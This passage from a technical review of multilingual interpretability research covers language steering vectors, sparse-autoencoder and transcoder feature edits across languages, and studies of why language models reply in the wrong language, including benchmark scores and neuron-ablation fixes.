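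Unlike Srivastav's scores, these scores depend on content, since the model has to solve the problem. The vectors evidently leave enough of the examples intact to be useful. But the output language plays little part in the test, because the worked reasoning in the mathematics examples stays in English and the researchers score only the answers. The experiment shows that a language vector can change how the model processes its input without destroying the content, but it doesn't show that the vector would produce a faithful reply in Swahili.

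#### Do related languages share a vector?

If the vectors represent languages, a related language's vector should work better than a distant one's. Kirtane and Huang tested this with Llama on MGSM, giving all vectors for a question the same length. Accuracy averaged 61.0% without steering, 65.9% with a language's own vector, 63.6% with the nearest language's, 62.4% with a random vector and 62.1% with the most distant language's. Random vectors thus account for 1.4 of the 4.9 points gained with a language's own vector, possibly because the search over layers and strengths finds a setting in which even a random change helps a little.

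A language's own vector fairly clearly works better than a random one, since it was ahead in 10 of 12 languages. The evidence for transfer between related languages is much weaker. The nearest language's vector beats a random one by 1.2 points, which is about one question if each language has 84 test questions, as the steps between scores imply. The results for individual pairs are also inconsistent. Catalan's vector raised accuracy in Galician from 64.3% to 71.4%, close to the 73.8% with Galician's own vector, but Galician's vector left accuracy in Catalan unchanged at 64.3%.

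The similarity between the vectors is more convincing. When Kirtane and Huang computed the vectors from the same translated sentences, the closest pairs were Hindi with Urdu and Catalan with Galician. Hindi and Urdu are closely related but written in different scripts, so the vectors must capture more than the alphabet. Some other groups, such as the one containing Arabic, Thai, Swahili and Vietnamese, do not follow language families.

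Vectors from such general sentences were less reliable for steering than vectors from solved problems. In Llama, the general-sentence vectors raised accuracy on MGSM from 64.3% to 75.0% in Galician but lowered it from 77.4% to 71.4% in Spanish. On XNLI, they lowered accuracy in Greek from 68.3% to 60.2%. Both kinds of vector come from comparing translations, so both should contain the difference between the languages. The vectors from solved problems may also capture differences in how the model represents questions and answers in the two languages, which could explain part of their benefit.

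## Editing individual features for concept and language

The language vectors of Srivastav and of Kirtane and Huang come from averages over many sentences, so each may combine several properties that differ between two languages. For finer control, researchers split the model's computation into small parts and edit only those that seem to represent a concept or a language.

### From hidden states to features

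A sparse autoencoder, the kind of trained dictionary that Qian and Scherrer used, rewrites each hidden state $h$ as

$$h = b + \sum_i z_i\,v_i + \varepsilon$$

Each $v_i$ is the direction of one feature, and $z_i$ is its activation, the amount of that direction in this state. Most activations are zero. The vector $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active.

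To edit a feature, they change its activation and leave the rest of the state alone, including $\varepsilon$. If the activation of feature $i$ changes by $\Delta_i$, the new state is

$$h' = h + \Delta_i\,v_i$$

A feature edit is therefore a kind of steering vector whose direction comes from the dictionary rather than from comparing average activations.

A transcoder breaks down the computation of a layer's feed-forward network, rather than a hidden state. It learns to predict the network's output from its input, using only a few active features at a time. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the hidden state at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and every later one.

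Researchers use these features to draw an attribution graph, a map of which features led to an answer. Anthropic's methods paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes how they build a replacement model in which the transcoder stands in for the feed-forward networks. They add back the transcoder's errors for the prompt in question and hold the attention patterns fixed. The direct influence of one feature on another is then simple to calculate. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, define it in a form equivalent to

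$$a_{n \to n'} = \sum_{s} g_{n'}^{\top}\,J_s\,f_n^{(s)}$$

where $f_n^{(s)}$ is what feature $n$ writes at layer $s$, $J_s$ describes how this reaches the place where feature $n'$ reads, and $g_{n'}$ is the direction to which $n'$ responds. The researchers discard features with little effect on the answer and group the remaining ones by meaning.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers edit the same features in the original. The graph doesn't show why an attention head attends to one token rather than another, because the method takes the attention patterns as given.

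### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese and compared the three graphs.

The three graphs have a similar structure. Features for the idea of smallness and for antonyms together activate features for largeness. In parallel, other features detect the language of the text, for example from an opening quotation mark in French, and promote the word for "large" in that language. Of the 27 features in the groups that the researchers call multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three pruned graphs, so some of the shared features differ in influence across prompts.

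Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the operation (antonym), the operand (small) and the language one at a time.

| Part replaced | Where the edited features are | Answer after the swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operation: antonym to synonym | Middle layers, last token | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand: small to hot | Early layers, at "small", "petit" or 小 | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
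| Language | First few layers, last token | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

The replacement features for the first two swaps came from English prompts, but the model still answered French prompts in French and Chinese prompts in Chinese. Llama 2 similarly expressed a concept from a German word in Chinese, but here the researchers moved a few features instead of a whole state. They also separated the operation from the operand. They compare the antonym and synonym features to function vectors, and the first swap resembles the fact experiments in which a relation from an English prompt produced a Spanish answer.

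To swap the operation, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the antonym features and set the synonym features to six times their activation in the English synonym prompt. In all three languages, the answer changed at about four times the activation in that prompt. One likely reason the edit had to be so strong is that the prompt still contains a request for an opposite, which works against the edit. The transcoder may also have missed some of the synonym features. The later layers can use English synonym features in French and Chinese, but the test does not show that these features have the same effect at their normal strength.

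The language swap is compatible with the patching experiments, in which replacing the last hidden state in the first few layers never changed the output language. The swap reaches further than a patch at one early layer, because a cross-layer transcoder feature that reads from an early layer can write to many later ones. The researchers also held the edited features at their new values up to a chosen layer, which prevented the model from undoing the change before then. The swap's success therefore does not mean that the output language is settled at an early layer. The input and output languages are also the same in these prompts. The swap shows that the output language depends on features that register the language of the text, but it does not show how the model chooses the output language in a translation prompt, where the two languages differ.

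#### English as the default

Lindsey and colleagues also used the graphs to examine whether models "think in English". They conclude that the middle-layer features are multilingual but English has a privileged role in the output. The multilingual features for "large" often promote the English word directly, whereas words in other languages depend more on additional features specific to the output language. English quotation marks mostly promote the English word indirectly, by suppressing features that would suppress it.

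This would explain why a model might fall back to English when researchers remove a language signal. The concept alone already makes the English word more likely, and a French or Chinese answer needs an additional signal. It also supports a middle position in the dispute over steering vectors, which is that all languages can share a concept even if it is more strongly connected to English words.

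#### More sharing in the larger model

To measure how often features are shared across languages, the researchers used Claude to translate paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese. For each layer and pair of languages, they divided the number of features active anywhere in both versions of a paragraph by the number active in at least one. They compared this share with the share for unrelated paragraphs.

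Translations shared the most features in the middle layers and the fewest in the first and last layers. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, and the difference was especially large for the English-Chinese and French-Chinese pairs, which use different scripts. This suggests that larger models share more features between languages, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

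The sharing measurement covers many texts, but the three swaps all come from one question. Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are successes. The swaps show that concept and language can be edited separately in this case, but not how often that is possible.

### Grammatical features that languages share

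In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages* (2025), Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues looked for features that languages share for grammatical properties such as tense, number and gender. They trained sparse autoencoders on layer 16 of 32 in both Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B, and tested them on 23 languages.

For each property and language, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise the property from a model's hidden states. They then estimated which features most influenced the classifier and compared the top 32 across languages. Up to half of these features were shared. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. The overlap was similar in Llama 3 and Aya, although Llama 3 was trained mostly on English and Aya was trained to be multilingual.

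In Llama 3, removing every feature that was influential in at least two languages lowered the classifiers' average accuracy to 61%, which the researchers describe as close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it almost as far, to 64%. The classifiers therefore rely mostly on a small set of shared features.

The autoencoders may exaggerate how much features are shared across languages, because Brinkmann and colleagues trained them on The Pile, which is mostly English. A feature that matters only in Turkish would have been rare in this text, so the autoencoders might not have learned a separate direction for it. The researchers checked that the autoencoders also reconstruct text in other languages well, but good overall reconstruction does not guarantee that such rare features are present.

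A classifier can rely on information that the model does not use when writing, so Brinkmann and colleagues edited single features during translation between English, French, German and Turkish. For example, they activated a past-tense feature while the model translated a present-tense sentence. They set the feature to a multiple of its highest normal activation at the last token of every generation step, and ran 64 examples in each setting.

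Editing one feature was often enough to change the grammar of the translation, and the edits rarely affected other grammatical properties. For some properties, though, editing one feature often failed, and some edits produced broken text. The researchers had to adjust the strength of the edit for each property and language. Some features with a large effect on the classifier had little effect on the text the model wrote.

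Zhang, Yu and colleagues studied the same question at the level of circuits, the sets of components that carry out a task. They found evidence that models can use the same circuit for a grammatical process in English and Chinese.

### Where language features sit

The researchers in these studies did not control the mix of languages in their models' training text. To vary the share of English, Harrasse and colleagues trained their own models. Four are GPT-2-style models with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, trained on web text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% of the text, depending on the model, and the other four languages shared the rest equally. The researchers also trained another model without any English, trained four 4-layer models on simple children's stories, and examined Llama 3.2 1B.

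For each transcoder feature, they measured how evenly its activity was spread over the five languages. If $p_l$ is the share of the feature's active text sequences that are in language $l$, the score is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \log p_l$$

A feature active in only one language scores 0, and one equally active in all five scores 1. A feature divided equally between two languages scores 0.43.

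In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end. The share of English made little difference, and even the model without English showed this pattern, with a peak at layers 5 and 6. A shared space can therefore develop without English or any other dominant language. English may still have a special role in models that learn mostly from English text, because the score measures how widely a feature is shared, not which language's words the feature promotes.

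The 4-layer models had similar scores throughout, so the three stages may appear only in models with enough layers. Harrasse and colleagues call the shared space an architectural property, but all the models they trained use the same basic architecture, so they could not compare architectures.

#### How late layers obtain the language

The language-specific features fall mainly into two groups. Many in the early layers respond to particular words or word pieces. Those in the last layers are more general, and a few are active on 50 to 100% of the tokens in their language. These late features promote words in the output language.

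The attribution graphs suggest that the late features get information directly from early features and the tokens' original vectors. A late feature for German can therefore add up many small signs that the text is German, without needing a separate decision about language in the middle layers. Harrasse and colleagues did find early features for the output language after a quotation mark, like those in Claude, but these did not appear consistently in other kinds of text. The neat group of features that Lindsey and colleagues replaced may therefore be partly a product of their prompt.

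To change the output language, Harrasse and colleagues set the late features for one language to zero and activated those for another, using activations from a translated prompt. Words in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking, but getting the exact word usually required editing additional features or searching over different strengths. They conclude that such edits can "reliably shift the model's output language", but give no success rate. Their evidence supports the claim that late language features influence the output, but doesn't establish that switching them is enough to change the output language.

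The researchers also report that each language's features overlap with those for English by 77 to 84%, and take this as a sign that languages converge towards English. Such high overlap is hard to reconcile with their definition, which counts a feature as specific to a language if at least half of the sequences on which it is active are in that language. A feature could then belong to two languages only if exactly half of those sequences were in each, which should be rare. The overlap figures must depend on some other measure, so they are poor evidence of convergence.

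#### Repairing an Arabic answer

Harrasse and colleagues also edited concept features. They asked their models for the opposite of "men" in each language. In the model trained on 90% English, the Arabic graph lacked a group of features for men and women found in most of the other languages. When they activated this group, the model gave the correct Arabic answer. In other failed cases, they strengthened the features for the answer and weakened features that copied "men" from the prompt.

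The search covered strengths of up to 30 in each direction, so the success shows only that some strength works. The normal activation might not have been enough. Still, the later layers could turn the added concept into an Arabic word. This suggests that the model failed because it did not activate the concept, rather than because it could not express it in Arabic.

### Changing the language with one feature

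If late features promote a particular language, editing one might be enough to change the output language. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It used Gemma Scope, a published set of sparse autoencoders for every layer, with 16,384 features per layer.

The researchers

1. ran the model on 1,000 English sentences and their translations into Chinese, Japanese, Spanish or French;
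2. calculated how much each feature's average activation differed between English and the other language, and kept the three features with the largest differences at each layer;
3. added that difference to one of these features while the model continued an English prompt.

The researchers tested the edits on 500 open-ended English prompts, such as "Artificial intelligence is important because". A language classifier checked the output language, and a multilingual text model measured how similar the output was in meaning to the prompt. Outputs in the wrong language scored 0 for similarity. For comparison, the researchers gave the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B the same prompts plus the request "Please generate in Chinese", or the equivalent for another language.

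| Output language | Outputs in that language, %: one feature / request | Average similarity to the prompt: one feature / request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 97.8 / 35.6 | 0.509 / 0.277 |
| Japanese | 93.8 / 59.8 | 0.435 / 0.444 |
| Spanish | 88.8 / 78.6 | 0.458 / 0.595 |
| French | 85.2 / 62.6 | 0.395 / 0.477 |

A single feature can change the language of most outputs. The rates are probably a little too high, because Chou and colleagues report the best of the three features for each layer. The request is also vaguely worded, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well a careful prompt would work.

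The similarity scores are harder to interpret because they combine language and meaning. Dividing each score by the share of outputs in the right language gives an estimate for those outputs alone. For Chinese, this estimate is 0.52 with the feature and 0.78 with the request, and the other languages have a similar gap, so the outputs from the request stayed closer to the prompt. Part of the gap may come from using a different version of the model, which might, for instance, repeat the question. Two independent English continuations of the same prompt had a similarity of 0.456, so the steered text seems to stay on topic. However, open-ended prompts have no single right answer, and the test cannot show whether the model would have expressed the same content in English.

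Edits for Spanish and French worked best at layers 29 to 36 of 42, a relative depth of 0.69 to 0.86, and edits for the other two languages worked best at similar depths. Edits in the early layers had little effect. The Spanish and French range begins very close to the relative depth where patching started to transfer specific non-English languages in Gemma 3 4B, 0.71.

Chou and colleagues also looked for the source of the language features. At layer 29, one attention head wrote much more strongly along the features' directions than the others. This held for all four languages, mainly when the text was in the language the feature represents. A different head dominated at layer 23. Steering improved sharply at both layers. It did not improve further at layer 30, where the heads' contributions were small and spread out, and the signal seemed to come mostly from layer 29. These measurements are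 correlational because the researchers did not disable the heads.

### A better dictionary and a better layer

This method depends on the dictionary containing a suitable feature. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) tests how the dictionary's training text affects language steering. For each layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the researchers trained one sparse autoencoder on English Wikipedia and another on an equal mixture of 21 languages. Everything else was the same, including the number of training steps.

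One experiment steered the model by adding a vector computed from all features rather than one chosen feature. The vector was the features' average activations over text in the desired language minus their average over text in the other languages. The model had to translate or summarise English text. The instruction was in one language and the steering vector was for another, so the two conflicted.

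In both tasks, the multilingual dictionaries got Gemma to produce the desired language more often than the English-only ones did, and the output was of higher quality. In Llama, the gains were smaller and mostly in quality.

The researchers also proposed a way to choose the layer before steering. They calculated one vector for each language and measured how strongly these vectors correlate. If $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, the shared part is

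$$f = \frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

and the separable part is $1-f$. If all the vectors point the same way, $f$ is 1, and if they are unrelated, it is close to 0. The researchers chose layers where the two parts are equal. Their reasoning is that the model needs shared structure to keep the content and distinct languages to switch between them.

This rule selected layers 14 and 23 in Gemma and layers 13 to 15 in Llama, and steering into a language different from the instruction's worked best near these layers. When the vector's language matched the instruction's, the best layers were later in Llama and earlier in Gemma. The researchers acknowledge that 0.5 is a convenient definition of the balance point. Results from two models are also limited evidence for a general rule.

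Chou and colleagues found that editing later layers worked best in the same Gemma model. The two studies differ in the prompts, the number of features edited and the scores. Translation quality depends on preserving a particular sentence, so an earlier edit may work better because it leaves the model more layers to rebuild that sentence in the new language. The best layer therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

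### Why some feature edits fail

These successes contrast with Qian and Scherrer's feature edits, which failed to produce English at the last position of a translation prompt. Several differences could explain this, but no experiment has varied them one at a time.

**The direction of the language change** may matter most. Chou and colleagues steered away from English, and *Multilingual Steering by Design* also used only other languages as targets, whereas the failed edits were meant to produce English. If English is the default, it may have few features of its own to activate. Harrasse and colleagues found fewer high-frequency features for the dominant language than for the others, and in Claude the English quotation-mark features act mostly indirectly. Wong and colleagues' finding that removing English features has little effect also fits this explanation.

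The experiments also edited different layers. The failed edits were around the middle of the model, where copying a whole state begins to transfer English, whereas Chou and colleagues' single-feature edits worked best in the last third. A language may at first depend on many weak signals, which late features then combine into a strong one. If so, editing a few features would be enough late in the model but not in the middle.

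Editing only one position is less likely to be the main obstacle, because replacing the whole state at that position did change the language. It can still weaken an edit, though. Lindsey and colleagues needed to change only one word, and Brinkmann and colleagues repeated their edits at every step of a longer translation. The prompts used by Chou and colleagues also contain less that would counteract an edit than a translation prompt does, since they include English text but don't request a particular language.

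A poor dictionary can also make an edit fail at every layer. *Multilingual Steering by Design* found almost no benefit from LLaMA Scope, a published set of autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B. LLaMA Scope's features separated languages less well than the original hidden states did, so the dictionary had lost information. The researchers attribute the failure to the dictionary's design and its mostly English training text. The English text alone probably doesn't explain it, because their own English-only dictionaries for Gemma also worked best at the layers the rule selected.

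Closely related languages are harder to separate. In *Multilingual Steering by Design*, the vectors for languages in the same family were highly similar, so pushing a model towards Swedish would also push it partly towards Danish and Norwegian. The four languages that Chou and colleagues tested are easier to tell apart from English.

A direct test would reverse Chou and colleagues' method by using Chinese or French prompts and editing features for English. If editing single features failed at every layer while patching the whole state worked, the cause would probably be how the model represents English. If editing single features worked only in the late layers, layer depth would be the better explanation.

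## Why models answer in the wrong language

Models sometimes write in the wrong language by mistake, even when researchers haven't edited their language features to change the output language. This is called language confusion, and it doesn't include ordinary borrowing, such as "AI" or "Python" in a Japanese text.

*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms of language confusion. An Arabic question might get a reply entirely in English, an Arabic reply with some English lines, or an Arabic reply with a stray English word.

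### The Language Confusion Benchmark

To measure how often this happens, Marchisio and colleagues built a benchmark covering 15 languages. It has 2,600 monolingual prompts, where the model should reply in the language of the prompt without being told to. The other 4,500 prompts are cross-lingual. They are written in English and request a reply in a different language, such as an essay in Korean.

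Let $R$ be the set of all replies, $E_L$ the replies with at least one line in the wrong language, and $E_W$ the replies with at least one word in the wrong language. The two main scores are

$$\text{line-level pass rate} = \frac{|R \setminus E_L|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{word-level pass rate} = \frac{|(R \setminus E_L) \setminus E_W|}{|R \setminus E_L|}$$

A reply fails if even one line or word is in the wrong language. The word-level rate is calculated only from replies whose lines all pass, so a model that answers 99 of 100 Arabic questions in English could still score 100% on it.

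The fastText classifier checks each line of more than four words. Single words are too short for it, so the researchers used simpler rules. For responses in non-Latin scripts, they looked for lower-case English dictionary words. For responses in Latin scripts, they looked for characters from other scripts, so the benchmark misses a stray English word in a French sentence.

The original scores show how much models differed in 2024. The table gives line-level pass rates, in percent, for instruction-tuned models, which their developers trained further to follow requests.

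| Model | Monolingual | Cross-lingual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 70B | 48.3 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 46.0 | 30.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.0 | 81.4 |
| Mistral Large | 69.9 | 58.2 |
| Command R | 98.6 | 68.1 |
| Command R+, August 2024 version | 99.3 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 92.4 |

Llama 3 70B failed on all 100 Korean questions, while Llama 3.1 70B passed on all of them. Cross-lingual prompts were still harder even for the best models, especially when the instructions were complex. GPT-4o passed on about 97% of the simpler cross-lingual prompts but only 82% of the complex ones. Longer prompts did not clearly lower pass rates.

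### Results for newer models

Scores for newer models depend heavily on whether English words count as errors. In *TLPO*, Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese on four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. A reply passed only if every word was in the right script. On cross-lingual prompts, 93.7% of replies passed when the researchers ignored English words, but only 43.9% when English counted as an error. On monolingual prompts, the figures were 96.1% and 83.5%. The strict rule overstates the problem because it also counts abbreviations and technical terms as errors.

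Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, avoided this ambiguity by using translations from English whose human reference contains no Latin letters, so any Latin letter in the model's version is probably a mistake. They did not use the original benchmark because some of its prompts call for mixed languages and its classifier makes errors. The table shows the percentage of translations with at least one stray character.

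| Model | Chinese or Japanese characters | Latin letters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.67 | 1.06 |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.27 | 5.07 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.5 | 12.1 |

Large commercial models in 2025 rarely answered translation prompts in the wrong language. These prompts state the output language clearly, so errors might be more common in other uses.

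Results from one model may not apply to others. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (Philippy, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ran the 2024 benchmark on six models with up to 4 billion parameters. The language pairs that caused confusion were more similar within a model family than between families.

### Sampling, examples and tuning

Marchisio and colleagues also tested what makes confusion more or less frequent, mainly in Command R. One factor is the sampling temperature $T$, which controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one. If $s_w$ is the model's score for a wrong-language token and $s_r$ its score for a right-language one, their probabilities have the ratio

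$$\frac{P(w)}{P(r)} = \exp\left(\frac{s_w - s_r}{T}\right)$$

Lowering the temperature helps only if the right language is already more probable. A wrong-language token that is half as probable as the right one at a temperature of 1 is only about a tenth as probable at 0.3, but one that is twice as probable at 1 becomes about ten times as probable at 0.3.

In Command R, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered the word-level pass rate on monolingual prompts from 97.2% to 86.5%, and to about 75% in Japanese and Chinese. The line-level pass rate varied much less. Across all the sampling settings tested, it stayed between 96.8% and 98.9% on monolingual prompts and between 64.0% and 68.2% on cross-lingual prompts.

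The researchers also tried beam search, which follows several partial replies at once and keeps the most probable ones. Going from one partial reply to ten lowered the cross-lingual line-level rate from 74.1% to 68.4%, meaning that wrong-language replies became more common. This suggests that these replies are not mostly bad luck in sampling, since a search for more probable replies should then have made them rarer.

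Solved examples and further training had larger effects. The table shows line-level pass rates for the base version of Command R after different changes.

| Change to the base model | Monolingual | Cross-lingual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question-and-answer format only | 85.3 | 20.9 |
| One solved example | 94.1 | 90.7 |
| Five solved examples | 99.0 | 95.0 |
| Instruction tuning in English | 77.8 | 78.3 |
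| The same, then preference tuning in English | 74.3 | 85.7 |
| Instruction tuning with 10% multilingual data | 98.3 | 78.2 |
| The same, then preference tuning with 50% multilingual data | 98.9 | 89.4 |

The solved examples were in languages other than the one the model had to answer in, so the model could not copy the output language from them. The examples probably made the task clearer. English instruction tuning taught the model to follow requests such as "Reply in French", but also made it more likely to answer a French question in English. Adding a small amount of multilingual data nearly removed this side effect.

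The side effect is larger in the Llama models. Across Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese, the average line-level pass rate was 94.7% for the base version of Llama 3 70B and 12.1% for the instruction-tuned version. Base models do not always answer the question, and the base version of Command R sometimes translated it instead. But Llama 3 could evidently write in these languages before tuning, so its failures afterwards do not come from a lack of ability.

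### The token where the language changes

A confusion point is the position of the first token in an unintended language. Marchisio and colleagues found nine such points across five of Command R's replies to 15 Chinese prompts. At these points, the model was choosing among 3.56 candidate tokens on average, compared with 1.61 elsewhere. The entropy of its choice, a measure of uncertainty, was 1.228, compared with 0.356. In one reply, the software happened to pick the English word "called", which was only the third most probable candidate but had a probability of 0.221.

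In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) tested how much depends on this one token. They used the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, which had a line-level pass rate of 36.5% on the benchmark's monolingual prompts. Their comparison model, a version with additional multilingual instruction tuning, had a pass rate of 96.8%.

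Whenever Llama 3 switched to the wrong language, the researchers

1. located the confusion point with fastText;
2. replaced the token there with the corresponding token from the multilingual version's reply to the same prompt;
3. measured the language of the resulting reply again.

The pass rate rose to 68.9%, including English prompts, which almost never fail. Without them, it rose from 32.0% to 66.8%. The gain varied by language. The pass rate rose from 34% to 86% in Italian but only from 23% to 45% in Korean.

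A single token can therefore set the language for the rest of a reply, as it did after late patches in Gemma. But about a third of the non-English replies still failed, so the model often reverted to the wrong language. Some replacement tokens may also have been poor choices, because the multilingual version's reply may not have matched the original up to that point.

Most of these failures were probably whole replies in the wrong language. Before the replacement, 39.9% of lines were in the right language, only slightly more than the 36.5% of replies that were entirely in the right language. If many replies had started correctly and switched later, the first figure should have been much higher, so the confusion point must usually be at or near the start of the reply.

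### From a Chinese question to an English token

Nie and colleagues applied the tuned lens at every layer to the hidden state just before the wrong token, to see how that token arises. They counted how many of the ten closest tokens were in English and how many were in the language of the prompt, and added up the probabilities in each group. They compared the results with those from correct replies in Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish and Chinese.

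One of the benchmark's Chinese prompts asks for a short introduction to the poet Li Bai (李白). Llama 3 8B replied entirely in Chinese to only about 32% of the prompts from this source. The following example applies the average readings to this prompt. Its tokens are invented, and it assumes that the reply starts with the poet's name, either as 李 or as "Li".

1. **Early layers.** The hidden state at the last position of the prompt does not yet resemble an answer. The tuned lens returns mostly English tokens, even though the prompt is in Chinese.
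2. **Middle layers.** Attention has brought information about the poet to the last position. English tokens still dominate, whether the reply will turn out right or wrong.
3. **Last few layers, correct reply.** Chinese tokens rise steeply in number and probability, and 李 overtakes "Li".
4. **Last few layers, failed reply.** Chinese tokens stay behind, while English ones keep their lead or extend it.
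5. **Output.** In the failed case, "Li" has the highest score, and the software picks it. This is the confusion point.
6. **Next token.** The model now continues a text in which a Chinese question is followed by "Li". "Bai" fits, then "was", and the reply goes on in English.

The replacement experiment put 李 in place of "Li" after the fifth step, which would give the model a Chinese beginning to continue.

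Nie and colleagues conclude that confusion comes mainly from a failed transition in the last layers. *LinguaMap* (2026) similarly tracks language probabilities across layers with the logit lens, and uses the results to choose which layers to retrain.

The readings are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they seem. The researchers sorted the replies by output language, and the tuned lens is biased towards the model's output. Its last-layer readings therefore have to be English for failed replies and Chinese for correct ones, wherever the cause lies. The readings also depend on fastText to identify the language of single tokens, although Marchisio and colleagues avoided using it on text shorter than five words.

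### Switching off 100 neurons

Nie and colleagues next looked for the neurons behind the wrong token. A neuron here is one unit of a layer's feed-forward network, and Llama 3 8B has 14,336 of them per layer. When a neuron is active, it adds its own fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the hidden state. If $v$ is this contribution, $h$ the incoming hidden state, $a$ the output of the layer's attention component and $w$ the wrong-language token, the neuron's importance is

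$$\text{Imp}(v) = \log P(w \mid h + a + v) - \log P(w \mid h + a)$$

The probabilities come from applying the logit lens to the sum, so a neuron is important if its contribution alone makes the wrong token more probable.

The 300 neurons ranked as most important for each failed reply were mostly in the last layers. But the measure favours those layers because it ignores what later layers do with a neuron's output. An early neuron that causes later layers to produce English could score close to zero.

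The researchers compared three ways of choosing 100 neurons for each language and set those neurons' activations to zero while the model generated text. They reported the share of lines in the right language, a more lenient measure than the pass rate. The averages cover 14 languages and exclude English.

| Neurons set to zero | Lines in the right language, % |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.7 |
| Most often among the 300 most important | 35.8 |
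| Highest total importance | 67.1 |
| Largest drop in importance after multilingual tuning | 77.8 |

The best method therefore compares each neuron's importance in the original and multilingual versions. A neuron that matters in both may be needed for the content of the reply, while one that matters only in the original is more likely to cause wrong-language replies.

Nie and colleagues' edited model came within 10 percentage points of the multilingually tuned model in only four of the 14 languages: Portuguese, Chinese, Spanish and Italian. In Korean, it reached 40%, compared with 100% for the tuned model, and in Japanese 50%, compared with 96%. These figures do not support their claim that editing matches multilingual tuning for most languages.

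The effect carried over to other prompts. When the researchers chose neurons using one source of prompts and tested them on another, the share of correct lines rose from 39.9% to 74.3%.

General ability changed little on average. Accuracy went from 98.4% to 98.2% at judging the sentiment of reviews and from 46.4% to 44.9% on XNLI. XNLI accuracy changed more in some languages, such as Vietnamese, where it fell from 46% to 37%, and Turkish, where it rose from 46% to 52%. The perplexity of the generated text improved from 25.8 to 21.8, but this compares replies that were often in English with replies that mostly were not.

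Choo and colleagues instead changed the model's weights, training it only at confusion points. At each one, they took the 16 most probable tokens, checked which led to the wrong language, and trained the model to make those less probable. When English was not counted as an error, the share of fully correct replies, averaged over five tests, rose from 96.7% to 99.2%. Average accuracy on other tasks fell from 58.4% to 58.1%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on whole replies lowered it to 50.7%. When English was counted as an error, their method raised the share of correct replies from 63.3% to 77.6% but lowered accuracy by about two points.

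In a smaller test, training on three wrong-language tokens also lowered the probabilities of wrong-language tokens not included in the training. This suggests that such tokens depend on a common signal rather than the model making a separate mistake with each word.

### What causes the failure?

#### A conversion that does not happen

Nie and colleagues propose that the model forms its answer in a space close to English and the last layers fail to convert it into the intended language. The best evidence is the editing experiment, because it changes the output and most of the important neurons are in late layers. Patching results also fit this explanation, since specific non-English languages often transfer only in the last third of the layers.

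Removing neurons that promote the wrong language is often enough to restore the right one, so the remaining layers can still perform the conversion. The base version of Llama 3 also writes in the right language most of the time. The conversion is therefore more likely to be overridden than missing.

The middle layers may also still encode the language of the prompt, even when a lens shows English words there. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) found that the language of a text could be identified from the hidden states at every layer of Llama 3.2 1B. The language is therefore readable in the middle layers, but its signal may be too weak to determine the output.

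#### A weak signal against a strong default

Another explanation is that the model represents the requested language too weakly to override its default. This fits the findings that models return to English when researchers remove a language signal, and that English transfers before other languages in patching experiments. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) finds that English tokens receive more probability than Hindi, Spanish, French or German ones over the first few tokens of a reply, and describes this as a habit rather than a limit on what the model can do.

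If the language signal is too weak, strengthening it should help. Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, reduced language confusion in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 2B by adding language vectors, which they measured relative to the average over all languages. This is good evidence that the later layers can produce the right language when they receive a clear signal. It doesn't prove that the original signal was weak, because adding a strong enough vector could also overcome a different fault.

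As this account predicts, the wording of the prompt affects the language of the reply. Command R had a cross-lingual line-level pass rate of about 85% when the request for a language stood on its own, but 69% when the request was part of a longer instruction. Punglia and colleagues caused a switch to English with English examples, which also fits the account, and Chinese examples similarly led to replies in Chinese.

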